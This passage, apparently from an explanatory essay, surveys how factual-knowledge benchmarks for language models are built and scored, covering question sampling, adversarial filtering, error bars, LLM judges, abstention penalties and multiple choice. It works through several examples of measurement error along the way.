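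In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) tested how much this restriction matters. They kept the 41 relations but drew subjects at random from all of Wikidata, up to 100,000 for each relation. Their set, WD-KNOWN, has more than 3.9 million facts, many about subjects with no Wikipedia page or even an English name. They gave both sets to BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They ranked BERT's answers from most to least confident, went down the list for as long as at least 90 percent were right, and calculated the share of all the facts that BERT had supplied by then.

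| Relation | LAMA | WD-KNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% |
| Headquarters | 52% | 4% |
| Capital | 60% | 1% |
| Producer | 86% | 3% |

Obscure subjects probably explain only part of these drops. BERT could only fill a gap with a single token, and LAMA left out facts with longer answers. WD-KNOWN includes them, so BERT could not correctly answer a large part of the new set. Newer models don't have this limit. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than small models like BERT, but still did not give fully convincing results when asked to fill gaps in Wikidata.

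WD-KNOWN samples only its subjects at random. It takes its 41 relations from LAMA, and because of the cap, a relation with millions of facts counts about as much as one with 100,000. Removing the cap would not obviously improve the population, because Wikidata is lopsided too. According to Ghosh and colleagues, scholarly articles make up 38 percent of it, humans 10 percent and astronomical objects 7 percent. A test of randomly drawn entities would therefore contain more questions about individual scholarly articles, which most users don't want to know about, than about people.

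### Sorting facts by popularity

No sampling frame has the right mix of popular and obscure subjects for every purpose, so one option is to measure accuracy on each separately. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Head-to-Tail*, using 18,171 questions drawn from databases of films, books, academic work and general facts. They ranked the subjects of each type by popularity, using votes or views where they had them and otherwise the amount of recorded information, then cut each ranking into three groups with equal total popularity, called head, torso and tail. For film titles, the head has 767 entries, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million. They drew subjects at random from each group and used about the same number of questions for each.

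GPT-4 answered 40.3 percent of the head questions correctly, 33.4 percent of the torso questions and 19 percent of the tail questions. On films the figures were 59.3, 55 and 10.9 percent.

The film results show how someone could make the same model look better or worse by choosing the weights. The plain average of the three figures is about 42 percent. Each group has a third of the total popularity, so this is roughly how well GPT-4 would do if people asked about films in proportion to their popularity. But 99.94 percent of titles are in the tail, so if every title counts equally, the average is about 11 percent.

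GPT-4 is now an old model, so these levels are a poor guide to current ones. Popularity explained only part of its errors. For books, it scored slightly higher on the torso (24.3 percent) than on the head (22.8 percent), and even among the most popular tenth of all head questions, it answered only 46 percent correctly.

Knowledge can also vary by country and language. In 2025 Ghosh and colleagues analysed about 100 million statements that GPT-4.1 produced when prompted in English to list facts about one subject after another. Of the nationalities it mentioned, 31.5 percent were American and 3.6 percent Indian, although Americans make up 4.3 percent of the world's population and Indians 18.2 percent. About 91.5 percent of the content was in English, as expected with English prompts. These figures describe what the model mentioned, and it might be just as accurate about Indians as about Americans.

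A test with the same proportions would make it hard to compare the model's knowledge of Americans and Indians. Out of 1,000 questions about people, about 315 would concern Americans and 36 would concern Indians. If the model got half of each right, the margin of error would be 5.5 percentage points for Americans and 16 for Indians. To compare the two groups, a tester has to include far more questions about Indians, then reweight the results to get an overall score.

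### Borrowing exams

Exams are a convenient source because experts have already written the questions and checked the answers. The multiple-choice test MMLU covers 57 subjects and draws heavily on practice exams and study material, so it samples from what schools and professional bodies examine. For example, it has sections on US history and US foreign policy but none on the history of any other single country.

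Exam questions also reflect the conditions in which people take the exam. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent on MMLU, but Ghosh and colleagues found that only about 75 percent of a sample of the facts it had listed were accurate. They conclude that benchmarks make its knowledge look more accurate than it is. Guessing can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-4.1 would score about 90 percent if it knew 87 percent of the MMLU answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest. The two figures also differ in subject matter, format and grading, and MMLU tests reasoning as well as recall, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the choice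 of questions.

Reusing exams and older benchmarks also makes it more likely that the questions and their answers leaked into a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 40 percent will score 46 percent if 10 percent of the questions leaked and it gets all of those right. Benchmark makers can reduce the risk by keeping some questions private.

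### Keeping the questions that models fail

A benchmark no longer separates the leading models well once they all score above 90 percent. Many benchmark makers have responded by testing candidate questions on existing models and keeping the ones the models get wrong. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard, mostly academic questions. It accepted an exact-answer question only if every model in a panel that included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, it allowed one model to be right, since a model could guess the answer. SimpleQA had a much weaker filter. Its writers saw four responses from OpenAI models, nearly all versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question if at least one was wrong.

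The invented population from earlier shows how these filters change a score. Suppose the filter uses four models that make errors independently, and each has a 90 percent chance of answering a well-known question correctly, 50 percent for a middling one and 20 percent for an obscure one. SimpleQA's rule would keep 34 percent of the well-known questions, 94 percent of the middling ones and nearly all the obscure ones. Another model of the same ability would score 32 percent on the remaining questions, a little below its true score of 36 percent on the whole population. If all four models had to fail, the filter would keep almost none of the well-known questions, 6 percent of the middling ones and 41 percent of the obscure ones, and the score would fall to 22 percent.

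A model used to filter out the questions it can answer still scores above zero on those that remain, because some of its wrong answers during filtering were bad luck. *Humanity's Last Exam* likewise predicts that models will score slightly above zero when retested, because their answers vary and they can guess on multiple choice. A low score on a filtered test is therefore little evidence of how much of a subject a model knows, since the makers removed the questions it was likely to answer.

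The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Two equally good models, A and B, might each answer 700 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, with 550 of those in common. If the makers keep only the 300 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0 percent on the finished test and B, which answered 150 of them correctly, scores 50 percent.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a milder version of this with 18 language models. Filtering lowered scores most for models built on the same base as the filter, and the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. The filter also tended to keep questions whose answers human annotators disagreed about. One reason to expect this is that a good model will be marked wrong on any question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong reference answers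 and a model gets 80 percent of the other 970 right. Keeping only the questions it is marked wrong on would leave 194 sound questions and all 30 flawed ones, raising the flawed share from 3 to 13 percent.

The filter might have made SimpleQA unfairly hard for OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's, which weren't used in the filtering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent of the questions correctly, against 38.2 percent for GPT-4o, and the researchers concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. That is reasonable, but GPT-4o's lead might still have been larger without the filter. Checking this would require the models' scores on the discarded questions.

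In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify the harder ones. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set, and two newer Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. All three drops were statistically significant. A filter that disadvantages the models used in it and their relatives would produce drops like these. However, the scores of newer Gemini models hardly changed. The revision also changed the mix of topics and corrected some answers, so the filter may not be the cause.

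### How recent tests choose their subjects

Haas and colleagues revised SimpleQA partly to fix its choice of subjects. They found 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded, and they attribute this concentration to the question writers' incentives. These questions make up 2.7 percent of the test, so a model that had learned the dates would score up to 2.7 points higher than an otherwise identical one. The usual margin of error at a score of 40 percent is 1.5 points.

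To spread the questions out, Haas and colleagues allowed only one per source page, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics and answer types. They also removed 809 questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, so the test can't include facts found only on such sites.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, chose these fields partly because they account for 44 percent of US wages. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative documents, and testing them on models from several companies helped to keep the set difficult. SimpleQA, by contrast, includes questions on television and sport as well as science and politics,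 so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other without contradiction.

Even within AA-Omniscience, the best model depends on the subject. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, models from three companies led its six fields. The highest overall accuracy was 39 percent, on questions selected to be hard. Newer models have since appeared, but an overall average can still hide differences between fields that matter to a lawyer or a nurse.

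A third approach starts from what users ask. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a set of questions that reflect the interests of many users and have answers supported by Wikipedia. The set includes only questions that were difficult for models. Starting from users' interests makes the set more like real use, but filtering for difficulty undoes some of that by removing questions that users often ask and models usually answer correctly.

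### Error bars when questions come in groups

The usual margin of error assumes that each question is a separate draw. This fails when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, since a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Extra questions about the same passage then provide less new information than questions about new passages would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists use for similar data:

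SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of the products are positive and the error bar widens, but if scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the error bar stays about the same.

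Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. The questions were therefore only as informative as about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10 percent.

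Tests of facts can have the same problem, as the Colombian towns show, but the groups are harder to see. Passages and translations come with labels, while nobody labelled the 119 municipality questions as a group, so researchers would have to notice the group themselves before adjusting for it.

Comparisons between models can be more precise than single scores. If two models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, some of the luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out in the difference. With 1,000 questions, a standard error of 1.4 points for each model and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points. It would be 3.9 points if each model had answered a separate set.

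Few benchmark makers do any of these calculations. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 percent of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, says that scores are still usually reported without error bars.

### Questions outside the set

Even a perfect error bar would cover only questions like those in the test. Hu and colleagues call this problem availability bias, because a test can only reveal knowledge about topics its makers thought of. They found, for example, that GPT-4o-mini knew a lot about art periods and hobbies, which existing databases of facts do not cover. They borrow the term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used it for people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

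Their figures suggest the omissions are large. They had GPT-4o-mini list facts about millions of subjects, then checked samples of them. About 37 percent were in Wikidata, but web searches confirmed that about 74 percent existed. If both figures are right, at least 37 percent of the subjects were real but would be missed by any test drawn from Wikidata. Another language model judged the search results, so the exact share is uncertain.

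An older and broader objection applies to benchmarks presented as measures of a general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares them to a museum in a *Sesame Street* story that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Grover finds an odd mixture of rooms there, including one for carrots, and behind a door marked "Everything Else" he finds the outside world. Raji and colleagues argue that tests of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" are similarly arbitrary collections, because their makers used what was easily available instead of working from a theory of the ability. A larger collection would have the same problem, since it would still be a particular set of tasks presented as a measure of something general.

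Their objection concerns construct validity, or how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two standard checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate strongly, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others. If two tests of factual knowledge ranked models in very different orders, it would be hard to argue that both measure the same general ability.

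Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers for mentions of both benchmarks and language models, narrowed the results with a language model, and had 29 experts select and assess the final set. Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 42.6 percent reused data from existing benchmarks. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are only a rough guide to current tests of knowledge.

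These criticisms concern what people conclude from benchmarks, and fixed sets remain useful for narrower purposes. They are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat the test on a new model. Raji and colleagues don't dispute this, and describe how, from the 1980s, shared tests of speech recognition and translation let researchers check their progress every hour instead of about twice a year. Those tests worked well because each covered a specific practical task.

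A set with the wrong mix of questions can still rank two models correctly if one is better on every kind of question. Otherwise, the ranking can reverse. Suppose a second model scores 80 percent on the well-known facts in the earlier example, 45 percent on the middling ones and 30 percent on the obscure ones. It scores higher than the first model on the population (39.5 percent to 36) but lower on the test (64.5 percent to 71).

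Someone who knows what they will use the model for can avoid most of these problems. A hospital pharmacy that wants a model to answer questions about the 600 medicines it stocks can list them, look up how often staff ask about each, and draw its test questions in those proportions. The pharmacy doesn't need to test whether the model knows anything about art periods or Colombian towns. It would still need to check that the model gives the same answers when staff word their questions differently.

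## Grading short answers

The pharmacy would also have to decide which of the model's replies count as correct. A pharmacist could grade fifty short replies in an hour, but a benchmark with thousands of questions and dozens of models needs an automatic grader, and the common ones make enough mistakes to distort a knowledge map.

A question in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) shows where the mistakes come from. The question is where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters, and the reference answers are "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican". Suppose five models give the replies below.

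| Reply | Exact match | Word overlap | LLM judge with reference | LLM judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Barbican" (exact) | Right | 1.00 | Right | Right, if the judge knows the school |
| "In the Barbican arts complex" (paraphrase) | Wrong | 0.40 | Right | Right, if the judge knows the school |
| "London" (correct but coarser) | Wrong | 0 | Depends on its instructions | Probably right |
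| "Silk Street" (correct but not in the reference) | Wrong | 0 | Often wrong | Right, if the judge knows the address |
| "Southbank Centre" (wrong) | Wrong | 0.50 | Wrong | Possibly right, because it sounds plausible |

The last two columns describe how such judges tend to behave and are not test results for this question.

Exact match removes capitals, punctuation and articles such as "the", and checks whether the remaining text is identical to a reference answer. Word overlap gives partial credit through the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. The paraphrase has four words after "the" is removed, and one of them matches the reference "Barbican", so P is 0.25, R is 1 and F1 is 0.40. The wrong reply "Southbank Centre" shares one of its two words with "Barbican Centre"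 and scores 0.50, which is higher than the score for the correct paraphrase.

An LLM judge reads the question, the reference answer, the reply and some grading rules. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses a fairly typical prompt, under which the judge should accept other spellings, date formats and harmless extra detail, and reject a reply that offers several candidates without choosing one. If a question about London music schools has no reference answer, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of them.

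### What string matching missed

Exact match worked acceptably while question-answering systems gave answers of two or three words. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured what happened when language models began replying in sentences. They took 301 random questions from a standard benchmark, NQ-open, and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing which system produced it, and a third person settled the 202 cases where they disagreed.

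| System | Exact match | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no worked examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 worked examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², which looks up passages in Wikipedia | 53.2% | 73.1% |
| DPR, which also looks up passages | 45.9% | 58.8% |

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, scored far below EMDR² on exact match, but human judges ranked the version with worked examples first among all 12 systems. The examples raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 21 points under exact match but by only about 4 under human grading. Most of the exact-match gain probably came from teaching the model to phrase its answers like the reference answers.

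Human graders accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these meant the same as a reference answer but used different words. Another 21 percent were answers to questions with several possible answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly, and 15 percent were more or less detailed than the reference. The remaining 14 percent came mostly from ambiguous questions and wrong references. For example, the benchmark's reference answer for Mexico's largest ethnic group was the K'iche', but the correct answer was mestizos.

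Exact match still errs by rejecting correct answers when it grades newer models. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked two such models for concise answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes the same one-sided pattern. When Feng and colleagues instead accepted any answer that contained the reference answer, the number of correct answers rejected fell from 48 to 19, but 2 of the wrong ones were accepted.

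### When the reference is incomplete

An LLM judge handles different wording well, but it can't tell from the reference that another answer is also correct. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of a question about Beijing's former name, where the reference was "Peking" and omitted "Jicheng", an older name.

Feng and colleagues tested how much such gaps matter, using 998 answers that five older systems had given to questions from two benchmarks. People looked up the facts without seeing the references and labelled 400 of these answers, finding 272 correct and 112 incorrect (the rest were abstentions or could not be settled). A judge given only the references and asked for a right-or-wrong verdict rejected about 20 percent of the correct answers and accepted about 3 percent of the wrong ones. The dataset's own labels were based on agreement with the references, and Feng and colleagues estimate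 that about 30 percent of the answers labelled incorrect this way were factually correct.

An earlier sample included 26 answers that people judged correct but that were labeled incorrect in the dataset. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had relevant facts to consult gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

The paper's own grader, FactForm, accepts any answer that matches a reference and checks the others against a short note compiled from Wikipedia. A language model writes the note from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence the choice of evidence. FactForm misgraded about 8 percent of correct answers, compared with 20 percent for the simple judge, but it also misgraded about 7 percent of wrong answers, compared with 3 percent. It cost about four times as much per answer. The simple judge was more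 accurate on answers that the dataset labelled correct, so the extra evidence helps mainly where references have gaps.

Lee and five co-authors (2026) replaced correct references with incorrect ones and found that judges became unreliable when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. A judge that overrides the reference may reach the right verdict when the reference is wrong, but overriding it is harmful when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken.

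### Judging without a reference

References take time to write, and most questions one could ask have none. An LLM judge can grade without a reference by relying on its own knowledge. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this in three languages and found that judges tended to mark wrong answers as correct. Adding the reference changed up to 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings, and in a subset checked by people, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts.

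*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how much a reference answer helps a judge grade 500 question-answer pairs. It used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong answers, so random guessing scores 0.5. A judge with the reference scored 0.919, one with relevant background knowledge 0.852, and one with neither 0.645. The reference helped partly because correct answers often repeated it, so the judge could simply match the two. The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers.

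A map of what a model knows must show where its mistakes fall as well as how many there are. *No Free Labels* (2025) finds that judge models working without reference answers agree with experts mainly on questions the judges can answer themselves. If the judge and the model under test learned from similar text, both will be weak on the same obscure topics, so the judge will be least able to catch wrong answers on the topics where the model gives the most of them.

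### How much detail counts as correct

"London" is a correct answer to the Guildhall question, though less useful than "The Barbican". Graders differ in how they treat such answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs its human graders to mark "December" wrong when the reference answer is "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris".

Yona and colleagues wanted to give some credit for coarser answers, so they had a language model add less specific versions of the reference answers to 12,452 questions. If the reference answer for a person's birthplace was Westcliff-on-Sea, for example, the added answers were Essex and England. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched any level, and scored its informativeness separately as exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the level it matched (1 for the most specific) and λ sets how fast the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, the three birthplaces would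 earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

Yona and colleagues found that accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about 5 points when the models answered in the usual way. This was because the models nearly always gave specific answers, even when these were wrong. For example, when the team asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils was born, it gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958. The team therefore sampled several replies to each question and had a language model state what they had in common. With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

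The gain was larger for rare subjects. Accuracy on the most specific answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular, but accuracy counting answers at any level of detail stopped falling after a point. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models knew something about even very rare subjects, but in less detail. They may be right, but coarser answers are also easier to guess. They point out that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Some of their accepted answers are very loose, such as "a playwright" when asked who wrote *The Adding Machine*. A map can avoid part of this problem by reporting accuracy separately at each level, so readers can see whether the model knows the town or only the country.

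### How grading errors distort the map

Suppose a model's true accuracy in a region is p. The grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The grader accepts some of the correct answers and also some of the wrong ones, so

observed accuracy = p · sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, a true accuracy of 10 percent is measured as 22.5 percent (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.15), and a true accuracy of 90 percent as 82.5 percent. The measured difference between any two regions is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75, so strong and weak regions look more alike than they are, and a gap of 80 points shrinks to 60.

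Feng and colleagues' error rates show how real graders would affect the same two regions. BEM is a small model that other researchers trained to recognise equivalent answers.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | True 10% appears as | True 90% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.18 | 0.99 | 3% | 16% |
| BEM | 0.85 | 0.61 | 44% | 80% |
| LLM judge with references | 0.80 | 0.97 | 10% | 72% |
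| FactForm | 0.92 | 0.93 | 16% | 83% |

The judge with references gets the weak region almost exactly right but understates the strong one, where FactForm is closer. The best grader therefore depends partly on how much the model knows. Exact match rejected 82 percent of correct answers in this test but 42 percent in the earlier one, so error rates from one set of answers can't safely be reused for another.

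A tester who knows both rates can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the observed 22.5 percent, this gives 0.075 / 0.75, or 10 percent. Epidemiologists correct for imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way. The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

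People have to measure the two rates by grading a sample themselves. A second LLM judge can't replace them because it may share the first one's bias, as DeShong, Kannan and colleagues note in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). The sample also has to be large. If the specificity of 0.85 came from 100 wrong answers, its 95 percent margin of error would be about 7 points, and the corrected accuracy could be from 1 to 18 percent. Specificity matters most in weak regions because most answers there are wrong. Human grading is also imperfect. Kamalloo and colleagues' two human judges disagreed on 13.6 percent of answers, usually because the question was ambiguous, had several answers or depended on the date.

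The correction also assumes that both rates are the same in every region. Suppose specificity is 0.85 overall but only 0.70 on obscure topics. A true accuracy of 10 percent on those topics would appear as 36 percent, and the correction would lower it only to 28 percent. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that even a reference-free judge accepted correct answers at different rates for different types of question. Feng and colleagues expect a similar problem with FactForm, since thin Wikipedia coverage gives it less evidence for recognizing a correct answer that the references omit. This missing evidence can make obscure regions look too weak. Having people grade a sample in each region would deal with both errors, but 200 answers from each of 20 regions would mean grading 4,000 answers.

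### Scoring "I don't know"

A reply of "I don't know" is neither correct nor wrong, but most tests mark it wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention. Suppose two models each know 600 of 1,000 answers. One abstains on the rest, and the other guesses and gets 10 percent of its guesses right. The guessing model scores 64 percent and the abstaining model 60 percent, although the guessing model gave 360 wrong answers and the other gave none.

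Kalai and colleagues believe this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently, because developers want their models to do well on such tests. They support the claim with a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but they don't test it by training models under different marking schemes.

Their remedy is a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for an abstention. If a model has probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is

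c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer held at 60 percent confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under this rule the abstaining model in the example would average 0.60 points per question and the guessing model −0.44.

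They also want the test's instructions to state the threshold. A tester can then vary the threshold and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

A survey of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and *Humanity's Last Exam*. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing a falsehood. Grading errors further encourage guessing, since a judge with a specificity of 0.85 accepts 15 percent of wrong answers.

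Tests designed for factual knowledge take more account of abstention. AA-Omniscience subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, which corresponds to t = 0.5. SimpleQA reports an F-score equal to twice the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts. This lowers the reward for guessing but doesn't remove it, because another guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40 percent therefore gains from guessing whenever its confidence is above 20 percent.

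Penalties are open to several objections. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who is using the model and for what. They also call the division into correct, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", since it ignores how serious an error is and how a model hedges. Yona and colleagues' results raise a more specific concern. When they told a model that it could say "I don't know", its errors fell from 42 to 31 percent, but it declined to answer 17 percent of questions. When they combined several replies, the model declined only 6 percent and gave correct but less specific answers to 16 percent.

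Penalties can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes training models with a judge that had no reference answers. As the judge was made stricter, wrong answers fell from 31 to 2 percent for one model and from 18 to 0.4 percent for another, but the models refused more questions, including ones they could have answered. At one strict setting, they withheld about 25 known answers per 100 questions. Rejecting answers at random during training led them to withhold about as many when the overall rate of abstention was the same. These effects came from training, so a penalty that a tester applies only to the final score would not directly cause them.

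Errors in grading can lead to unnecessary abstention too. Feng and colleagues used exact-match grading to choose a rule for how much to trust each model's stated confidence. When they accepted only answers with confidence of at least 80 percent, the chosen rule discarded 57 more correct answers per 100 than using the stated confidence directly, but only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the difference in quality between the two rules was smaller and could have been due to chance.

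Another approach is to have the model answer and state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If a model states 60 percent confidence, the penalty is 0.16 points for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold.

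When mapping what a model knows, it is safest to report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Readers can then choose their own penalty for wrong answers and distinguish a model that often abstains from one that often answers wrongly.

### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of these grading problems. The model picks a letter, a program compares it with the answer key, and the options fix the level of detail. For the Guildhall question, the options might be the Barbican, the Southbank Centre, the Royal Albert Hall and Covent Garden, so nobody has to decide whether "London" or "Silk Street" is acceptable.

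With multiple-choice questions, guessing distorts the map instead. Blind guessing among four options has the same effect as a grader with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.75. A region where the model knows 10 percent of the answers scores 32.5 percent, and one where it knows 90 percent scores 92.5 percent, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 60, as it did with the imperfect judge. The correction is now (observed − 0.25)/0.75, but it works only if the guesses are blind. If the model can rule out two wrong options whenever it guesses, the weaker region scores 55 percent, and the correction lowers that only to 40 percent.

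Some human exams have penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, so a blind guess was worth nothing on average. That penalty corresponds to t = 0.2 in Kalai and colleagues' formula.

Multiple choice also tests recognition instead of recall. A model that can't come up with "the Barbican" may still pick it from a list, perhaps because the word often appears near "Guildhall" in its training data. People who ask a chatbot where the school is don't usually give it options to choose from. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model relies on partly different components for different question formats, which is another reason not to assume that a multiple-choice score would carry over to open questions.

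## Asking about one fact in many ways

Most benchmarks ask about each fact once, in one wording, so they can't distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it stores but failed to produce. Researchers can begin to tell these apart by asking about the same fact in several ways, such as rewording the question, reversing it, translating it, or letting the model reason first.

In July 2020 Gwern, who blamed bad prompts and settings for most of GPT-3's apparent failures, wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Failed prompts can't prove absence because there is always another prompt to try, but they are evidence of it. Suppose half of all sensible prompts get a stored fact out of a model, and prompts succeed or fail independently. Ten different prompts for a stored fact would then all fail about one time in a thousand. After ten such failures, anyone who still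 believes the model has the fact needs a reason to think this one is unusually hard to get out.

One correct answer doesn't prove that a model knows a fact, since the model can be right by luck. If its guesses are right one time in four, ten tries will include at least one correct answer 94 percent of the time. People who keep adjusting a prompt until the right answer appears may also hint at the answer, because they already know it. One remedy is to require most of the answers to be correct. In eight tries, the same guessing model has a 90 percent chance of at least one correct answer but only a 3 percent chance of five or more.

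A majority rule screens out only guesses that vary. A model that guesses a birthplace from the sound of a name will make the same guess all eight times, and sometimes that guess will be right. To exclude guesses like that, testers need facts that are hard to guess.

### When a fact counts as known

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 3 of 10 phrasings. It knows the fact if one correct answer is enough, doesn't know it if most answers must be correct, and knows it to a degree of 0.3 if the answers are averaged. The choice of rule can change a map a great deal. In a hypothetical test of 100 facts, a model gets 40 right in all ten phrasings, 20 in eight, 20 in three and 20 in none. It knows 80 facts under the first rule and 60 under the second, while its scores under the third add up to 62.

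| Rule | Known facts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Correct in at least one phrasing | 80 |
| Correct in most phrasings | 60 |
| Correct in every phrasing | 40 |
| Average over phrasings | 62 |

The average is suitable for estimating how often users will get a right answer, provided the phrasings resemble what users type. "At least one" is better for checking whether a model reveals private information, because one leak is enough. Adding phrasings can only raise the count under "at least one" and lower it under "every", so neither figure means much unless the tester says how many phrasings were used.

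### Empty shelves and lost keys

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate encoding from recall. Encoding a fact means storing it, and recalling it means producing it when asked. In their title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but can't produce.

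The researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the opening paragraphs and write questions about those facts. They then removed facts with answers that were ambiguous, easy to guess or could change, which left 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

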